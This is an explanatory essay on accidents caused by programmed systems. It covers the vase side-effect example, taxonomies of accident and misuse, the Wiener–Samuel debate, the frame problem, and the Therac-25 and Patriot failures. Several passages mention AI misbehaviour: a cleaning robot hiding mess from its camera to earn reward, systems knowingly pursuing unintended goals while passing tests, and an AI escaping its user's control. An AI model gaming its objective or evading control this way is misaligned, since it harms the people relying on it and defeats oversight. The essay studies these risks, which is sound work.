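# Unintended harm from programmed systems in open environments

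## What counts as an accident when a program acts in an open environment

Harm from a programmed system is unintended when nobody who built or used the system wanted it. A *programmed system* here means any machine whose behaviour comes from written code, from training towards an objective, or from both. This includes spacecraft software, share-trading programs, driverless cars and the language models that now operate computers on their own. Some of the harm comes from errors in the code, and some comes from machines that do exactly what their designers told them to in a world containing things the designers never mentioned. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote about this second kind in 1960.

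For example, a robot delivers parcels inside an office building. Its designers score it on speed alone, and its software picks the route with the best score. A vase stands on the shortest route. Driving around it would take two seconds longer, so the robot drives into the vase and breaks it.

No part of the robot has failed. A system's *objective* is the quantity or instruction by which it selects its actions, and this robot's objective includes delivery time but not vases. (An objective in this sense is part of a calculation and does not imply feeling.) The *specification* is the written or coded statement of what the system should do, as distinct from what people want from it. The designers specified only fast delivery, but they also wanted the vase to stay intact. The breakage is a *side effect*, a change to the world that the objective neither requires nor measures.

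*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in its path. The vase has been a stock example in AI research since then. A designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and the designer may not manage to anticipate and penalize every such harm. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment assigns no value to the rest, so the robot may choose a destructive route for even a tiny gain on the task.

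*Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent* (2024) reproduces the effect in a small simulated world where a program must fetch a key and reach an exit, with one vase on the shortest path. The experimenters first used Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns from trial and error which action brings the most reward in each position. Once the learning had settled, they counted 215 encounters with the vase over 300 evaluation episodes. When they let a language model contribute to the reward, the count was zero. The simulation had only one breakable object, so the 215 can't be used to estimate how often real robots break things. The experiment does show that ordinary learning, even when it works properly, does not protect an object that the reward leaves out.

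Even a competent designer may leave out a wish such as keeping the vases intact. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that people forget to state such wishes because their surroundings already satisfy them, as when the vases are whole before the robot arrives. The paper connects this with the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI: a description of an action must say what stays the same as well as what changes. Its proposed remedy is a program that infers people's unstated wishes from the condition of the room. If a person has been walking around the room and the vase is intact, she probably cares about it. In tests, the program spared a vase that the person would have walked into if she had not avoided it. It broke one that stood far from any route she would have taken, because that vase being intact was no evidence of what she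 wanted.

A board game is a *closed environment*, a setting whose possible states and rules are all specified. A chess program may play badly, but there is nothing else on the board for it to damage. The simulated world with the key was closed too, and its builders could have protected its one vase with a single penalty. An office building is an *open environment*, where nobody can list in advance all the objects, events and other actors that will matter. Roads, stock exchanges and the internet are also open. Openness is a matter of degree, and a fenced-off warehouse falls between a chessboard and a street. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to become much more likely as environments grew more complex. They also expected more trouble from systems that act directly on the world than from systems that only make recommendations, since people may get no chance to correct a direct action.

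### Where an accident can begin

From here on, an *accident* means harm that neither the designers nor the users of a system intended. It can come from the code, the objective, the learning process, or a situation nobody foresaw.

- **Code.** While OpenAI was training its language model GPT-2, a slip reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write fluent text that was as offensive as possible, as Grey and Segerie recount in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).
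- **Objective.** A cleaning robot that earns its reward for an office free of visible mess could, in an example from Amodei and colleagues, cover the mess with something its camera cannot see through.
- **Learning.** The same robot, while trying out ways to mop, might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
- **Unforeseen situation.** A program that runs a power grid may not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and may overload the line and black out its customers, an example that comes from Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind.

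These starting points overlap. The reversed sign was a coding error that produced a wrong objective, which the training then optimized very well. An investigator could reasonably classify that night's incident at OpenAI under either heading.

Policy writers often use "malfunction" for all of these cases. In *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University, Arnold and Toner (2021) warn that the potential harm from malfunctions grows as machine learning spreads. The word fits the case of the reversed sign, but it poorly describes the case of the vase, because the delivery robot worked as designed and had no broken component.

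### Accident, misuse and harm with no single author

If an employee with a grudge orders the robot to ram the vase, the damage is the same, but the event is *misuse* rather than an accident because someone deliberately used the system to do harm. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that combines many earlier lists of AI risks, accordingly records intention separately from whose action led to the risk and at what stage of a system's life it arose.

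Accidents and misuse do not cover every kind of harm, however. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, point out that when people talk in these terms, they focus on the last step before the harm, where some engineer was careless or some user was malicious. They propose asking whether the risk would have fallen by much if one person or organisation had behaved differently. Sometimes it would not have. Their example is the European railways of 1914, which ran as intended and which nobody misused. The interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent but disputed reading of the history, this helped to bring on the First World War and to widen it. Harm of this sort, which arises among many actors with no single one at fault, is *diffuse harm*.

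The most careful sorting of these cases comes from Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, who classify harm by accountability. They borrow the method of fault trees, in which safety engineers start from an event they want to avoid and branch through yes-or-no conditions until they have covered every possibility. Critch and Russell start from harm to a whole society and put up to five questions:

1. Is there a unified group, such as a company or an army, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If there is none, the case is *diffusion of responsibility*.
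2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If they did not, the harm was *bigger than expected*, as when something leaks from a laboratory or a free product turns out to be surprisingly addictive.
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If they did not, the harm was *worse than expected*.
4. Did they intend the technology to harm anyone? If they did not, but saw the harm coming and let it happen for the sake of profit or influence, the case is *wilful indifference*.
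5. Were the creators acting for a state? The answer divides intended harm into *criminal weaponisation* and *state weaponisation*.

Critch and Russell concede that an exhaustive scheme can still be useless, such as one that sorts disasters by whether the day of the month was a prime number. Theirs is useful because of its first question. Later questions about what "the creators" expected make sense only if there is an identifiable group of creators, and there may not be one when many separately built systems interact. The scheme also separates cases that look alike from outside. In one story in *TASRA*, a company releases a program that drafts replies to emails and learns from which drafts people send. Users send more of them when the program has made them nervous about offending the other person. Over the years, it teaches much of the population to distrust one another. The company is clearly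 accountable, and it expected a large effect but no great danger, so this counts as harm that was worse than expected. The story is fiction, but each step is ordinary for a product that learns from clicks.

Critch and Russell wrote about harm on the scale of a society, but their questions also apply to harm as small as a broken vase. Harm that was bigger or worse than expected is accidental. Both kinds of weaponisation are misuse, including their example of someone using a delivery drone's software to carry explosives. Harm that results from diffusion of responsibility is diffuse harm.

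People disagree about whether harm from wilful indifference counts as an accident. Suppose the robot's designers did not want the vase to break, but knew about it, worked out that replacing it would cost less than the lost seconds, and shipped the robot anyway. Krueger (2023), in the LessWrong post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, would not call this an accident, because the side effect was known. He thinks the word makes an obvious risk that people neglected sound unpredictable. Several readers objected in the replies. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing.

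The replies seem right about usage, at least in engineering, where "accident" has never meant that nobody was at fault. Like them, the definition above counts harm as an accident if neither designers nor users sought it, whether or not they foresaw it. Negligence is a separate question to be settled case by case. But Krueger's second complaint still holds. People who hear "accident" tend to conclude that developers should simply take more care, and they overlook the incentives that push developers to take less. Competition between companies can be a large part of the cause of an accident, even when one company is accountable for it.

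### A broad sense and a narrow one

Even writers who agree about intention define "accident" differently. Amodei and colleagues use a broad definition that covers all five of their research problems: unintended and harmful behaviour that may come from a wrong objective, carelessness about the learning process, or other errors in building the system. Grey and Segerie's narrower definition excludes misuse and *misalignment*, in which a system pursues something other than what people wanted from it. They limit accidents to failures in which harm occurs without any human or machine realising what the consequences would be.

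Breaking the vase is an accident in the broad sense. Whether it is one in the narrow sense depends on what the robot "knew", which is surprisingly hard to settle. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind call it a mistake when a system did not know that its outputs would lead to harm the developer did not intend, and misalignment when it caused such harm knowingly. They note in a footnote that their notion of knowing is very broad. It includes a bias that a model has picked up in training and applies as if by instinct, and even the case where training has led a model to treat a harmful action as a good one. It is unclear whether the delivery robot knew. Its map may have marked the vase as a light obstacle that it could push aside, or its software may have predicted the breakage and given it a weight of zero.

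The broad sense is preferable here mainly because investigators can usually learn from documents and interviews what designers and users were trying to achieve. Finding out what a machine represented internally is much harder, and for most of the systems that have hurt people the question barely makes sense. The narrow sense also fits poorly with its own examples. Grey and Segerie count the reversed sign at OpenAI as an accident, but that error left the model with an objective directly opposed to what its makers wanted.

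The broad sense groups together cases that may need different remedies. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They argue that mistakes involve no adversary, so testing and other standard safety practices should work about as well on a machine's mistakes as on human ones. That is plausible for the power-grid program with a gap in its information. But the argument doesn't extend to all accidents in the broad sense, since these include harm from systems that work against their developers' intentions and might look fine in a test. The broad sense also leaves open how much a wrong objective and how much missing information contributed to any particular accident.

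Some cases are hard to classify under any definition. Rob Bensinger, in another reply to Krueger, imagines someone who tries to become a dictator with the help of an AI system and loses control of it. The user meant harm, but not the harm that followed. Bensinger would call this an accident, because the user's goals stopped mattering once he could no longer steer the system. That seems reasonable for the catastrophe, but the attempt is still misuse. Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas overlap and do not cover everything.

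### Three questions to keep apart

Asking what a robot knew leads easily to asking what it wants or whether it minds, which are real but separate subjects. A *feeling* is a state there is something it is like to be in, such as pain or fear. A system's *stakes* are what it stands to lose or gain, above all its own continued existence. Grey and Segerie, for instance, discuss the possibility that people might carelessly create artificial minds that suffer, which is a worry about harm to machines rather than harm they cause. One can ask the first question in the table without settling whether the robot has feelings or stakes.

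| Question | What it concerns | The delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system harm people unintentionally? | The effects of its actions on the world | Does the vase break, and does anyone step on the glass? |
| Does it act for its own sake? | Stakes | Does the robot itself lose anything if a parcel arrives late? |
| Can it be harmed itself? | Feeling, and perhaps stakes | Is the collision bad for the robot, as well as for its owner? |

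## Literal machines and the facts a program leaves out, 1950 to 1980

In 1949 Norbert Wiener, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drafted an essay for the *New York Times* predicting that machines would do what people asked for, not what they should have asked for. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* recounts that he and the editor could not agree on a version and that the draft ended up in an archive. Ten years later Wiener could support his argument with a working program, written by Arthur Samuel of IBM, that learned to play checkers and could beat Samuel after ten to twenty hours of practice.

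The simplest game-playing programs of the time scored every legal move by multiplying features of the position, such as pieces won or lost and freedom to move, by fixed weights and adding the results. They then played the move with the highest total. A human opponent could find a trick that beat such a program and use it every time. A learning program also used the record of past games to look for the weights that best separated wins from losses, so an old trick might stop working. The programmer chose the features and the rule for adjusting the weights, but did not know what weights the program would end up with.

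### Wiener's argument of 1960

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) concluded that machines like this could be both effective and dangerous because they got past some of their designers' limitations. The article appeared in *Science* and grew out of a lecture in Chicago the previous December. Its argument is fairly tight, although its four pages also take in Napoleon, slavery and the *Arabian Nights*.

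Wiener's argument begins with the speed of machines. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but argued that their criticism will come too late if they are still working it out when the machine finishes its task. He gave the example of a driver whose car hits a wall before he reacts to what he sees.

For an off switch to prevent harm, somebody must also know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. An operator who cannot keep pace with the machine's data is similarly helpless, even with a working switch.

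In *God and Golem, Inc*, a book he finished in 1963, Wiener defined learning as adjusting how a system responds so that it performs better by some criterion of merit. Checkers players want only to win, so winning is a sufficient criterion. In other tasks, the criterion has to represent many different wishes. Wiener's *Science* article illustrated the problem with "The Monkey's Paw", a W. W. Jacobs story in which a man wishes on a magic paw for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from his son's factory tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. Magic in such tales grants wishes literally, and Wiener expected the same trouble from machines. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, he argued, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

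The "if" matters because a badly chosen purpose does limited harm in a machine that people can watch and stop in time. Wiener was worried about a wrong purpose combined with actions too fast or too irrevocable to correct.

His industrial example was a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, Wiener wrote, on a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener gave no figures, but they are easy to supply. Suppose the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day, the market vanishes overnight, and the owner notices after 180 days. The unsold stock is the daily output times the delay:

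10,000 bottles a day × 180 days = 1,800,000 bottles

A machine that runs twice as fast leaves 3.6 million bottles after the same 180-day delay, though the off switch would have worked on any of those days. To keep the pile at 1.8 million, the owner of the faster machine would have to notice within 90 days. If the market shrinks to 4,000 bottles a day instead of disappearing, the slower machine leaves 6,000 × 180 = 1.08 million unsold and the faster one 16,000 × 180 = 2.88 million, so doubling the speed produces well over twice the surplus.

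An objective of bottles sold instead of bottles made would have prevented this particular overrun, but the owner would have had to think of unsold stock before starting the machine. In a passage of *God and Golem* reprinted in The Marginalian (2019), Wiener describes this as having to ask a machine the right questions in advance, without fully understanding how it will answer them.

Wiener's other example was a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war. Its designers could not train it on real wars, because enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and the techniques of war would change in the meantime. They would have to use a war game, as officers do. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country actually wanted, the machine might well find a policy that won on points but sacrificed the country's survival. A better scoring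 rule would help with that problem, but the next war might still not resemble the game.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a passage in which he denied that a machine was a genie, worked by magic or had a will. He wrote that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Wiener had quoted almost the same slogan at the start of his article, as a popular attitude that he thought people should reject entirely.

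The slogan is true of the rules, since Samuel wrote every instruction in his checkers program, including the ones for changing its weights. But if "put in" means that the programmer had it in mind, the slogan is not true of everything the rules lead to. Samuel did not have in mind the moves that beat him, or he would have defended against them. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature for *Fortune*, reports Samuel's explanation that the program won by memory, accuracy and speed, which allowed it to do in a few seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a man years. Samuel meant this to show that the machine was not superior to man in any deep sense. But his explanation also supports Wiener's first step, because nobody can check years of analysis in a few seconds.

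Samuel's description fits the bottle factory, but that doesn't make the factory any safer. No part has malfunctioned, and making the next unsalable bottle is a "subsidiary intention" correctly derived from maximum productivity. In an open environment, the programmer supplies only part of what determines the result, and here a fall in market demand made a productive factory ruinous.

Samuel's argument that machines have no will was stronger. Wiener had also compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters, and he warned that the machine takeover imagined by the Victorian writer Samuel Butler was coming nearer. A slave has purposes of his own, but nothing in Wiener's account of learning programs explains how a machine would get any. Samuel's reply is a strong objection to that passage. It is a much weaker objection to the factory and war game examples,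 where the machine pursues only what its owners told it to. Later versions of the claim that a machine without motives is harmless have the same weakness.

Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on a paper that Wiener had written in 1952. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, found the paper level-headed and contrasted it with Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with automation in later years. He judged Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified". He also quoted the 1952 paper's remark that the machine's dangers did not come from any independent will and were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". In a longer draft he called that conclusion still valid and complained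 that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings.

The two men were closer than this suggests. The bottle factory embodies its owner's shortcomings, and Wiener still thought in those terms near the end of his life. In a 1964 interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". The essay he drafted in 1949 also doesn't fit very well with the story of a calm Wiener who later became obsessed. The two men differed over whether a human failing becomes more dangerous once someone has built it into a fast machine. Wiener thought it does, and the arithmetic of the bottles supports him.

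Samuel's own comments give the best reason not to rely on the verdict of 1981. He observed that computers had found their main use in storing and processing information, and that the automatic factory had still not fully arrived. In his longer draft, he blamed the difficulty of connecting computers to the real world, and said people in the early 1950s had not appreciated how much even the most menial factory job depends on sight. By 1981 there had therefore been few machines of the kind Wiener was worried about, which act directly and quickly on a changing world, so the shortage of disasters was weak evidence about what such machines would do.

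### A telephone call in formal logic

By then, computer scientists had met the same difficulty when they tried to write down what a program would need to know, without giving it any way to see or handle objects. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving, in formal logic, that a plan would achieve its goal. They divided the job into two parts. The *epistemological* part is representing the world so that a solution follows from the facts. The *heuristic* part is finding that solution, and a faster machine helps with this search but cannot supply a fact missing from the representation.

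One of their examples is a telephone call. Ann (in the paper she is only *p*) wants to talk to Bob, so she looks up his number in the telephone book and dials it. The logic treats the world as a series of *situations*, where a situation is the state of everything at one moment, and an action leads from one situation to another. A fact such as "Bob is at home" can hold in one situation and fail in the next. At the start Ann has a telephone and a telephone book, the book lists Bob, and Bob is at home. There are two rules:

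- If Ann looks up a listed number, she then knows it.
- If Ann has a telephone and Bob is at home, dialling his number puts them in conversation.

The plan should obviously work, but the premises don't prove that it will. They state that Bob is at home and Ann has a telephone before she looks up his number. They allow for the possibility that looking up the number makes the telephone disappear, because no premise guarantees that either fact is still true when she dials.

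McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding that looking up a number leaves Bob where he was and Ann's telephone with Ann, and they admitted that the addition was ad hoc. This is the *frame problem*, which came up earlier with the vase. A program can need a very large number of such additions. With *n* actions and *m* facts that can vary, a programmer might have to write *n* × *m* of them. Ten actions and 50 facts require 500 statements, and 100 actions and 1,000 facts require 100,000, nearly all too obvious for a person to say. As one solution, they suggested copying the assignment statement in programming languages, which changes the variable it names and leaves every other variable alone.

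The rule about dialling has a different flaw, because it has exceptions that make it false. McCarthy and Hayes listed some of them. The page with Bob's number may be missing, the number may be inked out or misprinted, or Bob may have got his telephone only recently. Ann may be blind, the telephone system may be out of order, or Bob may suddenly be unable to answer. A programmer could add a condition to the rule for each of these, but people can always think of more exceptions. Nobody can list everything that might prevent an action from working, a difficulty that researchers later named the *qualification problem*.

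McCarthy and Hayes tentatively proposed a rule containing the word "normally", though they warned that their ideas might prove useless. In their example, if Bob is at home, dialling his number normally leads to a conversation. The program may then conclude that dialling will probably lead to one, unless its stored facts include something like "the telephone system is broken". They also considered attaching a numerical probability to every statement instead, but objected that people do not ordinarily have the information to fill in the numbers.

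Suppose that Ann cannot find Bob in the book. Strictly, she has learned nothing about whether he has a telephone. Most people would conclude that he doesn't, and most databases work the same way. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named this the *closed-world assumption* and defined it precisely. Under this assumption, if a program cannot prove a positive fact from what is on record, it takes the fact to be false. In Reiter's example, an airline database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, so the program concludes that the flight does not connect them.

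The assumption saves data entry. A town with 1,000 subscribers, each with one number, has a million possible pairings of name and number. Only 1,000 are correct, and without the assumption somebody would have to enter the other 999,000 as false. But the method presumes total knowledge of the subject, as Reiter stated explicitly. He thought most applications justified this. The presumption is certainly reasonable for an airline, which decides what flights it has, but less so for a telephone book, which doesn't list a subscriber who joined last week.

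The assumption can even produce contradictions. If a database records only that Bob is at home or at his office, the program cannot prove either one, so it treats both as false, which contradicts the record. Reiter proved that this never happens in a consistent database made up of *Horn clauses*, statements that each assert at most one positive fact and so cannot express such alternatives. The theorem guarantees only consistency, so the database can still be wrong about where Bob is.

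*Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981) lists a companion assumption, *domain closure*, under which the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. If a workman whom nobody has entered in the database is about to cut Bob's line, the program cannot refer to him, let alone represent his plans. A delivery robot likewise cannot refer to a vase missing from its map.

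### What later logic solved

Of these difficulties, logicians largely solved only the technical form of the frame problem, and it took them a while. *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) is an abstract for a workshop still devoted to logical solutions nearly two decades after the problem first appeared in print. Reiter later worked out one of the neatest solutions, which uses one rule for each fact that can vary. The rule says that the fact holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it held before and the action did not make it false. Ann has a telephone after any action that gives her one. If she already had one, she still has it after any action other than one that gets rid of it, such as selling it or dropping it in a river. In the smaller example above, 50 rules about change would replace 500 statements about what stays the same.

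The solution works only if the programmer has listed every action that can alter the fact. This is another closed-world assumption, about causes. If a neighbour calls Bob outside while Ann is turning the pages, and the program's list has no entry for neighbours, the program will still conclude, by a valid proof, that Bob is at home.

Later logics of default reasoning did something similar for the qualification problem. They gave "normally" an exact meaning, so that a program could draw the usual conclusion and withdraw it on learning of an exception. This is an advance, since the programmer no longer has to rule out every mishap before the program can conclude anything. But the program still has to receive word of a mishap. If it gets no report that the exchange is broken, it will conclude that Ann and Bob are probably talking. The closed-world assumption has a similar limit. Logic can establish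 when the assumption is free of contradiction, but the only way to establish whether the record is complete is to check it against the world.

Philosophers took up a broader frame problem, which *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* distinguishes from the logical one. The broader problem is how a reasoner can tell which of the many things it knows are relevant to what it is about to do, without checking them all. A more compact set of rules does not solve it.

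An incomplete program is not dangerous in itself. People manage with incomplete knowledge all the time, and the worst that happens to Ann is a wasted call. She hears that nobody has answered and tries again later. The owner of the bottle factory got no such signal for six months. If no programmer can list everything that matters in an open environment, then safety depends heavily on whether someone notices the error in time to act on it, as Wiener had emphasized in 1960.

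McCarthy and Hayes mentioned one way to get an intelligent program without writing down its knowledge. A computer could simulate natural selection, mutating programs in a demanding environment until a capable one evolved. They wrote that the method had not yet had substantial success but might work. They thought it looked dangerous because the designer would not understand how the program's intelligence worked and might be unable to control it.

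## Software accidents and the rise of system safety, 1985 to 2011

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave six patients massive overdoses. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the eleven machines in use at hospitals in the United States and Canada. Wiener had argued in 1960 that an off switch is little use to an operator who cannot tell what a machine is doing. One Therac-25 operator restarted the beam on a man it had just burned, because her screen showed that he had received almost no radiation.

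*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the fullest account, pieced together from lawsuits and regulators' files. Leveson later wrote in *Medical Devices* that no authority ever officially investigated the accidents, so some of what happened inside AECL remains unknown.

### The machine and its missing interlocks

The Therac-25 had two modes. For shallow tumours, magnets spread a beam of electrons before it entered the patient. For deeper tumours, the machine fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter evened out. The filter absorbed so much of the radiation that X-ray mode needed about 100 times the electron current of electron mode. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. It also had a third position, with a mirror and a lamp for lining up the patient, in which the beam was supposed to stay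 off.

A *hazard* is a state of a system that, under some conditions in its environment, leads to harm. The basic hazard in the Therac-25 was a strong beam current with the turntable in the wrong position. The previous model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which block the beam unless the equipment is in place. AECL left many of these protections out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing routines from older machines.

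AECL carried out a safety analysis in March 1983 using a fault tree, the kind of branching diagram that Critch and Russell later used. The analysis apparently counted only hardware faults. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they left out any that remained. They assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the event "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode". Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number.

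### Six overdoses

The first patient, in Marietta, Georgia, felt intense heat and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a typical single treatment is about 200. She lost her breast and the use of her arm. The physicist had asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam, and three days later its engineers told him it could not.

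Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed "P", for "proceed", after each pause until the fifth, when the machine locked itself. An AECL technician later estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL could not reproduce the fault, but suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position. It changed the switch design and claimed that the machine was now at least five orders of magnitude safer, but admitted that it was not sure of the cause. A consultant to the clinic recommended a separate device to check the turntable, but AECL did not install one at the time.

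The claim about five orders of magnitude soon misled hospital staff. In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. The physicist there later wrote that the staff had ruled out the machine because of AECL's figure. They x-rayed the patient's heating pad instead, to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL told them that no malfunction could have caused the burn and that there had apparently been no similar injuries.

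Leveson and Turner explain that more is known about the next two accidents, both in Tyler, Texas, because the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, kept investigating. On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up to correct it, pressed the return key several times to accept the other settings and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It treated the problem as a pause, the less serious kind of stop, and showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units she had requested, and she pressed "P" to proceed.

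The patient had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back and was getting up to find help when the second burst hit him. The operator could not see or hear him, because the treatment room was shielded, the video monitor was off and the intercom was broken. Simulations later suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area of about one centimetre. He died five months later. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, found nothing and suggested an electrical fault in the building. The hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

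The operator had good reasons to press "P". Many error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain them. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator testified that stoppages were routine and that her training had left her thinking an overdose was virtually impossible. The low dose reading was also falsely reassuring, because the program gave no warning when radiation overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose.

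### Eight seconds

After the second accident, Hager and the operator repeated her keystrokes until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will by typing quickly. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the error until Hager told them to type faster.

Once the operator had entered a prescription, the program took about eight seconds to set the magnets that steer the beam. It should have checked for corrections throughout this time and started again if the operator made any. But it checked only while a certain variable was switched on, and a delay routine switched that variable off at the end of its first run. Because there were several magnets, the routine ran several times, and the program missed any correction made after the first run.

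The operator's correction fell into this gap. One part of the program had already set the beam for X-rays and did not register the change. Another part, running at the same time, read the new letter and moved the turntable to the electron position. The screen showed the corrected prescription, and the program apparently did not check whether the beam and turntable settings matched.

The Therac-20 contained the same error. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, had noticed that his machine blew fuses as often as three times a week when a new class of students started using it, then ran well for months. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger traced the blown fuses to the bug that had killed two people in Tyler. His machine's protective circuits stopped the beam from coming on, which suggests that the interlocks missing from the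 Tyler machine mattered more than the bug.

The sixth overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, had a different cause. During setup, a routine ran several hundred times and added one to a counter each time. The program checked the turntable only when the counter was not zero. Because the counter occupied one byte, it rolled over to zero on every 256th run, and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" just as this happened, while the mirror was still in the beam's path. The patient was prescribed 86 rads and may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

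By then, AECL had told hospitals to remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and tape over the switch underneath. That might have prevented another accident like those in Tyler, but it did not fix the flaw in the counter. The final corrections included an independent sensor for the turntable and a circuit that cut the beam after a single pulse that was too strong, whatever the software did. Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing each flaw as it was found had not made the machine safe, because complex software always has another bug.

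### The Patriot's clock

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery, a radar and computer system that launches missiles at incoming ones, was running nearby but did not engage the Scud. The attack was deliberate, so the accident here is the battery's failure to respond. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), traces that failure to how the computer handled time.

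The army had designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. It was supposed to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place to avoid detection. In the Gulf it sat in fixed positions and faced Scuds flying at about 3,750 miles an hour. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the object would be next and marked out a region of the sky called the *range gate*. It then processed only radar data from inside the gate. The prediction depended on the object's velocity and the time. The internal clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the program multiplied the count by 1/10 to convert it to seconds.

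A computer that works in binary cannot store 1/10 exactly, just as nobody can write 1/3 exactly as a decimal. The binary digits are 0.000110011001100..., and the pattern never ends. The mathematician Douglas Arnold (1996), in *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, works out what happened when the Patriot's 24-bit register cut them off. The stored value was too small by about 0.000000095, so the computed time fell behind by that many seconds with every tenth of a second. Over 100 hours this gives:

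100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO's own figure is 0.3433 seconds, and its table shows the error growing in proportion to the running time:

| Hours of continuous running | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

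The distances assume a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the last distance would be about 575 metres, but the conclusion would be the same. Patriot officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which would happen after about 20 hours. At Dhahran the shift was roughly five times that, and the radar was searching the wrong part of the sky.

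*Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), by the computer scientist Robert Skeel, explains why the slow clock disrupted tracking. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both readings are about 0.34 seconds behind, the difference between them is still almost exactly right. But when programmers modified the software to cope with fast missiles, they added a more accurate way of converting the time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, and they did not insert it in all of them. The computer could therefore subtract a slow reading from an accurate one, which put the whole 0.34-second error into the result.

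The army had known about the problem since 11 February, when it received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after the system had run for eight hours. Officials thought that few other users ran the system for that long, and did not work out when it would stop tracking. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

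The clock error explains why this battery did not try to intercept the Scud, but an accurate clock might not have saved the soldiers, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

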